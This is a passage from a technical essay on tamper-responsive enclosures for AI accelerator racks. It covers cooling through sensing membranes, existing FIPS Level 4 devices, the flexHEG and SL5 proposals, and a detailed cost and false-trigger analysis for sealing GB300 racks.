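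The exclusion probably has more to do with software than with heat, because FIPS 140 covers a fixed set of firmware and a general-purpose computer runs whatever its owner loads. Still, the box was certified with its main heat source off, so the certification is not evidence that the sensors stay reliable around a server under load. There appears to be no public thermal test of this.

### What the box suggests about heat

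The membrane surrounds the inner box, so the computer's heat has to pass through it. A box for a 17 cm board has a surface area of about 0.1 square metres. If the membrane is a polyimide film 0.2 mm thick, its thermal resistance is 0.0002 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.01 K/W, so 100 W would produce a temperature difference of only 1 K across it. Removing the heat from the outer box is harder, because air from a fan might carry away only 25 W per square metre of bare metal for each kelvin of temperature difference, which would leave the box 40 K hotter than the air. Fins would reduce that difference.

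The temperature drop across the film is small because the film is thin and covers a large area, whereas the walls that failed earlier were either thick resin or the size of a chip. The top and bottom of a GB300 compute tray have a combined area of 0.68 square metres. If a closed loop inside the tray carried the 6.2 kW from its GPUs and CPUs to those two surfaces, and cold plates outside the film picked it up, the drop across the film would be about 9 K of the 60 K allowance. No coolant pipe would cross the boundary.

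This is only a calculation based on a borrowed geometry, and it may not hold in practice. An air gap of 0.1 mm beside the film would add 35 K, so the film would need grease or glue on both faces. The extra plates would have to fit around a tray 4.4 cm high. Like any sealed loop, this one would need pumps, and its coolant would age. The film would also be easier to peel off without resin over it.

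### Cables, battery and false triggers

Two ribbon cables carry everything that crosses the certified boundary. They are enough for a device that stores keys, but they could not carry the traffic between GPUs.

Private Machines filters the computer's power input and claims that an outside observer sees a signal 100 to 350 decibels below the true power draw. If those are decibels of power, the low end of the range would reduce a 100 W fluctuation to 10 nanowatts. FIPS 140-2 sets no tests for such extra protections, so the range is the company's own claim. A filter for a GB300 rack would have to pass about a thousand times as much power.

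The battery that keeps the microcontroller running sits outside the box, where the owner can replace or disconnect it. Private Machines will not reinitialize a box after a tamper event. That is tolerable for a blade with one small computer, but if the same rule applied to a sealed rack, a single false trigger could put 72 GPUs permanently out of service.

The certificate's sunset date is 23 May 2026, according to *ENFORCER R1* on sec-certs, a site that collects certification records. A successor, the R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to the site's *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

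IBM's Level 4 devices are cryptographic coprocessors, and a card powered by a PCI Express slot can draw at most 75 W. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how either company's tamper protection works, and suspect the companies rely partly on secrecy. They also note that someone broke the security of an older IBM coprocessor.

The two products show that a Level 4 boundary can surround a card or a small server board, but not whether one can surround a kilowatt chip while it is running.

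### The flexHEG enclosure

Petrie and Aarne designed their proposal, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), for accelerators from the start. It consists of the secure enclosure and the small auditable processor that checks workloads. The enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or a whole data centre. Petrie and Aarne plan for chips of up to 1,200 W. To handle the heat, they suggest the thin sensing layer, protected openings and closed coolant loop examined earlier.

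Petrie and Aarne's deadline rules out some of these options. They want flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may keep using that hardware for years. But on their timeline, even if a manufacturer had started building flexHEG into its accelerators in April 2025, when they published, the new chips would not displace older ones in frontier AI development until between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

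A sensor in the chip's own silicon has the best heat path but is on that slow schedule. AMD has already designed one for its Versal TR chips, yet expects production only in 2028. Any enclosure available sooner would have to be retrofitted around existing hardware, where the heat is harder to remove. Larger enclosures need not fit one particular accelerator, so Petrie and Aarne expect them to be quicker to design, especially if they match a standard rack such as the open MGX design that the NVL72 uses.

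A tamper-evident enclosure could be ready before a tamper-responsive one. It probably needs no battery and no way to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock cameras, as in the monitoring of nuclear materials. Data centres usually have cameras already. Seals and cameras also avoid most of the cooling problem, because they can reveal tampering with a rack's doors and panels without obstructing its coolant or air.

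Petrie and Aarne concede that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think an owner would struggle to do so across a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. The weakness is that evidence of tampering comes too late to stop an owner who has openly abandoned an agreement.

The prototype they mention belongs to the other half of the project. It checks workloads using high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power consumption, so it does not show whether an enclosure can be cooled or can resist attack.

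The checking processor would be easy to cool, so the difficulty of the enclosure comes from the accelerator beside it. Petrie and Aarne want the checking processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on a Blackwell chip. At the same efficiency as the Blackwell chip, it would draw about 1,200 W / 192 ≈ 6 W, which even the epoxy wall of a conventional HSM could dissipate.

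Encryption also adds heat, and the amount depends on where the boundary lies. Petrie and Aarne estimate, to an order of magnitude, that encryption would take about 3% of an H100's computing capacity for traffic to other GPUs, 11% for memory traffic and 0.5% for PCI Express traffic. For a 700 W chip, that is roughly 24 W, 80 W and 3 W. A boundary that left the memory outside would therefore add a lot of heat, while one around a whole server would add almost none. Dedicated encryption circuits should need much less power than these estimates.

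Two of their suggestions conflict with reliability. The first is to let several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the enclosure by disabling one of them. However, any faulty sensor can then cause a false trigger. The paired mesh layers described earlier reduce that risk by requiring agreement, but they leave the attacker fewer independent alarms to defeat. A designer might let any sensor stop the GPUs and require two to agree before destroying anything.

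The second suggestion is to close the enclosure permanently and include spare accelerators. If 2% of GPUs failed each year, a 72-GPU rack would lose about seven in five years. Petrie and Aarne think such failures could be easier to handle in the NVL72 than in a cluster of Google's TPUs, another type of AI accelerator. GPUs in an NVL72 communicate through central switches, while TPUs pass data along a grid, where one dead device complicates the routing.

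### TamperSec's claims

The company TamperSec develops physical enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advert on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, and that this stops attackers from stealing model weights and other confidential data or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The advert is for an engineer to design sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests that the product was still in development.

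These are the company's own claims. There appears to be no independent test of the enclosure's cooling or resistance to attack.

A focused ion beam can modify a chip at nanometre scale by cutting and rewiring individual circuits. In a LessWrong comment, jonathan h argues that these machines can work at the scale of an H100's features, with edits down to about 7 nm. He says the H100 is made on a "3nm" process, but NVIDIA uses an older 5 nm-class one. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because larger features are easier to edit.

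An ion beam machine works in a vacuum chamber, so the attacker first has to take the chip out of the server. The enclosure's sensors therefore only need to detect someone opening the box or removing a board, which is far easier than detecting a change of a few nanometres. A fairly coarse mesh could be enough for this attack, though it might miss a needle or an optical fibre.

Conductive traces would also have to be placed where they don't block heat. A plastic film carrying them conducts heat too poorly to sit between a 1,200 W chip and its cold plate, as calculated earlier. Wrapping the film around a server or tray would avoid this problem, but the coolant would need pipes or a closed loop. Judging whether TamperSec has solved the cooling problem would require knowing where it places the traces and how many watts its enclosure can handle.

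### Guarding the room

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the boundary is a building. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report for protection that could plausibly stop the world's most capable state attackers. Thiergart and colleagues envision an attack with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The standard is a preliminary draft, and they want AI companies to be able to meet it by 2028 or 2029.

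All equipment that can reach protected information sits in a Red Zone, an area whose walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present, and everyone else needs an escort. Systems that hold model weights sit in radio-shielded racks inside this zone, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

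Heat is a much smaller problem at this scale. Thiergart and colleagues require penetrations for ventilation, power and fire suppression to preserve the barrier, and ordinary building pipes can meet that requirement. A hall of 100 GB300 racks gives off about 13.5 MW. Removing that heat with a 10 K rise in water temperature takes roughly 320 litres of water a second, through supply and return pipes about 52 cm wide or several narrower ones. A probe that came in through a pipe would still be metres from the nearest chip. Staff can replace pumps and treat the coolant, as long as they escort any outside technicians.

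The shielded racks are harder to cool. They must meet NSA 94-106, the radio-shielding specification that MIRI doubted a rack enclosure could match cheaply. Racks without fans don't need the largest openings. Coolant could enter through bundles of metal tubes 3 mm wide. An empty tube of that width passes only radio waves above 58 GHz. Filling it with water lowers that threshold to about 7 GHz, but 10 cm of water should weaken the additional waves by about 100 decibels. Power lines would need filters, and data would need optical links.

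The standard bans wireless devices in Red Zones, so an operator would need an exception to use radio tamper sensing, even though a transmitter inside a shielded rack should leak very little.

Even in this building, the chips still need their own tamper protection. Thiergart and colleagues want this protection wherever confidential data exists unencrypted in an AI accelerator, including the computing cores, memory and key storage. The operator chooses the mechanism, and the response may include erasing sensitive data. They say current products fall short because makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their accelerators should resist. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation also depends on the server's CPU. Thiergart and colleagues urge companies to approach chipmakers early, since such features take years to develop.

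RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes the building approach further. It proposes facilities that only run trained models, with fixed software, limited connections and one-way data links called data diodes. Running models suits a large boundary because requests and answers need little bandwidth, as the eight-rack calculation showed. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. RAND says operators could build them now with proven technologies, but the next step it proposes is detailed design and prototyping, so the evidence so far is for the components rather than a complete facility.

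The table compares the products and proposals for which enough detail is available.

| Design | Inside the boundary | Power | How heat leaves | Response to intrusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCER R1 | One small server board | Perhaps 100 to 150 W | Through the membrane and metal walls | Erases keys | On sale; certified in 2021 with the computer off |
| IBM cards | A cryptographic coprocessor | 75 W at most from the slot | By conduction through the wall | Erases keys | On sale |
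| flexHEG enclosure | Anything from a chip to a data centre | Up to 1.2 kW per chip | Thin sensing layer, protected openings or closed loop | Erases keys or disables the accelerator | Proposal |
| SL5 facility | A guarded area with shielded racks | Whole data centres | Building cooling through protected penetrations | Guards respond; chips may erase data | Draft standard |

Building security responds to an intruder more slowly than a tamper-responsive enclosure does. Thiergart and colleagues require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. An H100's PCI Express connection carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, so an intruder who had already attached a working device to it could in principle read about 19 terabytes in five minutes. That is roughly 270 times the size of a 70-billion-parameter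 model stored at one byte per parameter. This is one reason to keep a fast tamper response on the chip.

Guards make the tamper response easier to design. An intruder in a Red Zone has only minutes, and even a corrupt insider has to work around a second person, whereas the designers of a verification scheme have to assume that an owner can spend months on one rack and practise on spares. A Red Zone enclosure could therefore use a coarser mesh and a removable cover, which would make cooling and repairs simpler.

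An enclosure can't rely on that relief when the owner is the suspect. Under the draft standard, the company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility, so a rival state would have no reason to trust the guards or the alarm records. MIRI's eight-rack perimeter is closer to what that state would need, because the verifier operates the monitoring equipment and inspects the hardware. Without such a perimeter, the sealed enclosure has to protect the rack on its own.

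## What the enclosure costs relative to the hardware

Premise 7, that the enclosure costs too much for the hardware it protects, is probably wrong about the parts. A mesh, its monitoring circuits and its power filters might cost about 1% of the price of a rack. Sealing the rack permanently costs far more, because failed GPUs can't be replaced. A response that destroys the chips is also expensive, because one false trigger that burns out 72 GPUs loses about $3.4 million. Even an average of one every 340 years would cost as much as the parts.

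### What the hardware costs

NVIDIA does not publish prices for its racks, and outside estimates differ widely. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) has the best evidence, a set of purchase orders for GB300 racks with the figures slightly altered to hide the buyer. The rack costs just under $5.0 million in these orders, or about $5.7 million once installed and running. Each GPU module costs $40,000 to $50,000, and the 72 modules total about $3.4 million.

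MPAK's *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (2026) reports an analysts' estimate of about $4 million for the same rack. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives $6 million to $6.5 million, citing an unnamed source. The source adds that many quoted prices leave out a proper warranty, which may explain part of the spread. The calculations below use $5.0 million.

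The next generation of racks costs more. Tom's Hardware gives $5 million to $7 million for a Vera Rubin rack and MPAK gives $6 million to $9 million, while Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, puts the parts alone at $7.8 million. An enclosure that costs the same for both generations would therefore be a smaller share of the newer rack's cost.

An eight-GPU B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to Reuters' *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

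HSM makers usually quote prices privately. Certified cards and network appliances sell for very roughly $10,000 to $50,000, and the comparison here assumes $20,000.

| Device | Price | Power | Price per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified HSM card (assumed price) | $20,000 | 75 W at most | At least $270 |
| One GB300 GPU module | $40,000 to $50,000 | 1.4 kW | $29 to $36 |
| Eight-GPU B300 server | $550,000 | 14 kW | $39 |
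| GB300 NVL72 rack | $5.0 million | 135 kW | $37 |

### Cost per watt and share of value

If half the price of the HSM pays for its tamper-responsive shell, the shell costs $10,000 to protect 75 W, or about $133 per watt. At the same rate, protecting a 135 kW rack would cost $18 million, more than three times the price of the rack. But a $10,000 enclosure for the rack would add only 0.2% to its price.

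The two measures differ because the cost of a shell depends on how much surface the sensors cover, how many cables and pipes pass through it, and how many units the design cost is spread over, not on watts. A rack gives off 1,800 times as much heat as the card but has only about 200 times the surface. Scaling the $10,000 by surface still gives more than $2 million, over 40% of the rack's price. That figure is probably far too high as well, since most of an HSM's price covers engineering, certification and profit on a small production run.

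Adding up the parts is more reliable. Two mesh layers with 940 zones each would need at most about $20,000 of monitoring circuits, at the €10 per circuit that Götte and Scheuermann achieved. The circuit boards for 19 square metres of mesh might cost $6,000. Frames, insulation, batteries and door contacts could add $5,000 to $10,000, and filters and shielding another $4,000 to $19,000 if MIRI's estimate is right. The total is $35,000 to $55,000, so $50,000, or 1% of the rack's price, is a reasonable figure for the parts.

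### What the under-1% estimate covers

MIRI estimates that the parts for its eight-rack perimeter would cost between $35,000 and $150,000. That is about 0.1 to 0.5% of what the racks cost, at its assumed price of $4 million each.

The range is wide mainly because of the power filters. MIRI had to estimate their mass-production price from the cost of the components, which it doubled to cover assembly and testing for the lower end. It assumed economies of scale from worldwide deployment, which a first buyer would not have. The metal costs far less. MIRI prices the raw steel for 68 square metres of panels at $310 to $445, though cutting and assembling the panels costs more.

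MIRI marks the estimate as work in progress. It holds best for units that only run trained models, which need a handful of optical converters on their data links. A unit used for training would need hundreds, at hundreds of dollars each. One $500 converter for each of the 576 GPUs would cost $288,000 in total, almost twice the top of MIRI's range.

The figure leaves out guards and inspections, which MIRI expects to cost more than the enclosure. Dismantling ten racks in one inspection would destroy about $50 million of hardware, which is 1% of the value of a 1,000-rack site but 10% of a 100-rack site. Guarding also costs less per rack at large sites. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people and perhaps $500,000 a year, or $500 a year per rack at 1,000 racks and $5,000 at 100.

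MIRI's design also avoids the most expensive features of a tamper-responsive enclosure. It has shielding and monitoring but no sealed mesh that erases keys or destroys chips, so staff can still repair the racks and a faulty sensor cannot cause a $3.4 million loss. The estimate is good evidence that shielding is cheap, but it does not give the price of a sealed rack.

### Adding up the full cost

The full cost of one enclosure over its life is

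C = P + D / N + K + S + W + r × L × T

P is the cost of parts, D the cost of design and certification, N the number of enclosures that share D, K the cost of extra cooling equipment and energy, S the cost of lost space and power capacity, and W the cost of downtime, including GPUs that fail and stay broken. The last term is the expected loss from false triggers, where r is the number per year, L the loss from each, and T the life of the rack, assumed to be five years.

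**Design and certification.** Petrie and Aarne suggest that a major outside effort to develop flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. That covers the checking processor, the software and a tamper-evident enclosure, which they estimate would take 2 to 10 person-years. They would make a highly secure tamper-responsive enclosure a separate project. If that project cost as much as their whole budget, it would add $2,000 to $20,000 per rack when spread over 5,000 racks, or $100,000 to $1 million per rack (2 to 20% of the price) when spread over 100. A single 1 GW site could hold several thousand racks, so the largest buyers could spread the cost by themselves. A new rack design would require repeating some of the work.

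**Cooling.** A sealed loop could use an in-rack coolant distribution unit. One rated at 250 kW added about $32,000 in Data Gravity's purchase orders. Electricity for the extra pumping would cost less than $1,000 over five years at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. If the building uses chillers and has to supply water 5 K colder, the extra energy might cost another $24,000, assuming that cooling normally takes a fifth as much power as the rack. Letting the chips run slower instead would cost more, since even a 3% loss in performance wastes about $170,000 of a $5.7 million installation.

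**Space and power.** Data centres charge mostly by the kilowatt, so a few centimetres of mesh and insulation around a liquid-cooled rack cost little. Data Gravity cites a North American wholesale rate of about $196 per kilowatt per month, or $2,350 a year, which puts the extra 0.2 kW of pumping at about $2,000 over five years. Space costs more for air-cooled designs, because the spinning cage described earlier would leave room for only three servers where four fit now.

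At about $500 an hour, a 72-GPU rack that starts work a week late because someone has to inspect and arm its enclosure loses $84,000, more than the enclosure's parts cost. The hourly value depends on the rental market. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a server from $40,228 a month, or $6.89 per GPU-hour, which is about $500 an hour for 72 GPUs. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said a 1 GW facility could earn about $40 billion a year. A 135 kW share of that is $616 an hour, a similar figure. Both of these numbers are rough, because Huang was selling equipment and some of the facility's power goes to cooling.

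The largest cost comes from GPUs that fail and cannot be replaced. At the 2% annual failure rate assumed earlier, a rack that nobody can open loses an average of 5% of its capacity over five years, worth about $280,000 of the installed price. Buying spares in advance for the seven GPUs expected to fail would cost more, at $330,000. At a 0.5% annual failure rate, the loss would be about $70,000.

| Item | Cost per GB300 rack over five years | Share of rack price |
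|---|---|---|
| Parts | $50,000 | 1% |
| Design, shared by 5,000 racks | $2,000 to $20,000 | Under 0.5% |
| Cooling equipment and energy | $33,000 to $56,000 | 0.7 to 1.1% |
| Space and power capacity | $2,000 | Under 0.1% |
| One to seven days' delay at installation | $12,000 to $84,000 | 0.2 to 1.7% |
| Failed GPUs that nobody replaces | $280,000 | 5.6% |
| Total before false triggers | $380,000 to $490,000 | 8 to 10% |

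If trusted technicians could open the enclosure once a year, the annual day of downtime and the GPUs waiting for repair between openings would cost about $120,000 instead of $280,000. The total would then be 4 to 7% of the rack's price, but each opening would give an attacker a chance to tamper with the hardware.

### What a false trigger costs

Parts worth $50,000 cost $10,000 a year over five years. False triggers cost more than the parts when their annual rate is higher than

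r = P / (T × L)

The loss L depends almost entirely on the response. The table assumes that staff need eight hours to check a rack, reload its keys and restart it, and that an inspector takes three days to arrive.

| Response to a false trigger | Loss each time | Rate at which the loss equals the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Erase keys, restart after eight hours | $4,000 | 2.5 a year |
| The same, while the rack is training with 100 others | $16,500 | One every 20 months |
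| Lock the rack until an inspector arrives | $36,000 | One every 3.6 years |
| Disable the four GPUs of one tray | $190,000 | One every 19 years |
| Disable all 72 GPUs | $3.4 million | One every 340 years |

The second row is higher because racks that train a model together have to wait for each other. If 100 other racks each lose 15 minutes while the job restarts without the failed rack, the lost time adds $12,500.

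Sensors can be quite unreliable if a false trigger only erases the rack's keys. One false trigger a century, the limit used earlier for a single mesh, would then cost $40 a year per rack. If a trigger disables every GPU, the same rate would cost $34,000 a year, more than three times as much as the parts. Even with the two-layer mesh, which triggers falsely about once every 200 years, the loss would be $17,000 a year.

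The $3.4 million may be too low because it leaves out the income lost while the owner waits for new GPUs. Three months at $500 an hour adds about $1.1 million. It may also be too high, because a rack halfway through its life has lost half its book value, and Data Gravity warns that rental rates fall with each new generation. But Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA, rental rates for the B300 have risen more than 60% since its introduction, and customers renewing leases on older Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. While rental rates hold up like this, the full replacement price is a better estimate than the depreciated value.

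Giving each of the 18 compute trays its own enclosure would reduce the expected loss from false triggers about twelvefold. The extra sensing zones would cause roughly 1.5 times as many false triggers, but each would destroy an eighteenth as much.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) says the false-trigger rate depends on how the designers calibrate the sensors, and calls for thorough tests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per rack in 340 years, the designer needs about 1,000 rack-years without a false trigger. A site with 1,000 racks could collect that in one year by running the enclosures with the destructive response switched off. Its owner could break the rules more cheaply during that year, so the test would have to be finished before a treaty relied on the enclosures.

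Those averages also assume that racks fail one at a time. A software fault or deliberate attack that triggered the response in 1,000 racks at once would destroy $3.4 billion of GPUs. Petrie and colleagues require the design to resist such triggering, since an enemy might prefer to trigger the response rather than evade it. Locking the rack first, as suggested earlier, would reduce both risks.

### How much a buyer would pay

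Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase would become a significant burden at 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires the system, and 20% if it has high-level political support. On a $5.0 million rack, these limits are $50,000 to $100,000, $250,000 and $1 million. A permanently sealed rack, at 8 to 10%, is within only the 20% limit. One that technicians open every year is close to the 5% limit.

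In a 2024 report with other colleagues, they were more optimistic about the cost of parts. They saw no major reason to expect a high marginal cost for enclosures, though this would depend on the design. They also described a prototype that should cost under $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, but it was not meant to meet all the security requirements. They assumed one accelerator per enclosure, so staff could swap a faulty unit much as they do today. That avoids most of the loss from failed GPUs, but brings back the difficulty of passing 1,200 W and thousands of data links through a small boundary.

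At current prices, an operator could absorb the cost. Data Gravity puts the cost of a GB300 rack at $2.88 per GPU-hour at 80% use. An extra $450,000 per rack over five years adds about 18 cents per GPU-hour. By Data Gravity's figures, a drop to 60% use would add 96 cents. DataPacket charges $6.89 per GPU-hour. A company that fears losing its model weights might consider 18 cents cheap, and Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially for that reason.

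In a verification scheme, the owner pays for the enclosure, but the other side gets most of the benefit. The owner would accept the cost only to get an agreement, and a cheaper tamper-evident enclosure may provide enough assurance. Nobody has published an attack test on an enclosure of this size, so the owner also does not know how much security it provides.

A breakable enclosure can still be worth its price if breaking it costs more than the alternative. According to Reuters, a B300 server costs about $1 million in China, where US export rules restrict its sale, or $450,000 more than in the United States. That premium is about $56,000 per GPU. Someone who only wants unrestricted computing power would have little reason to spend much more than that per GPU on defeating an enclosure, because smuggled chips would be cheaper. For a rack with 72 GPUs behind one boundary, each break would therefore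 have to cost an attacker roughly $4 million. An attacker who wants the model weights, or a state abandoning a treaty, would pay much more.
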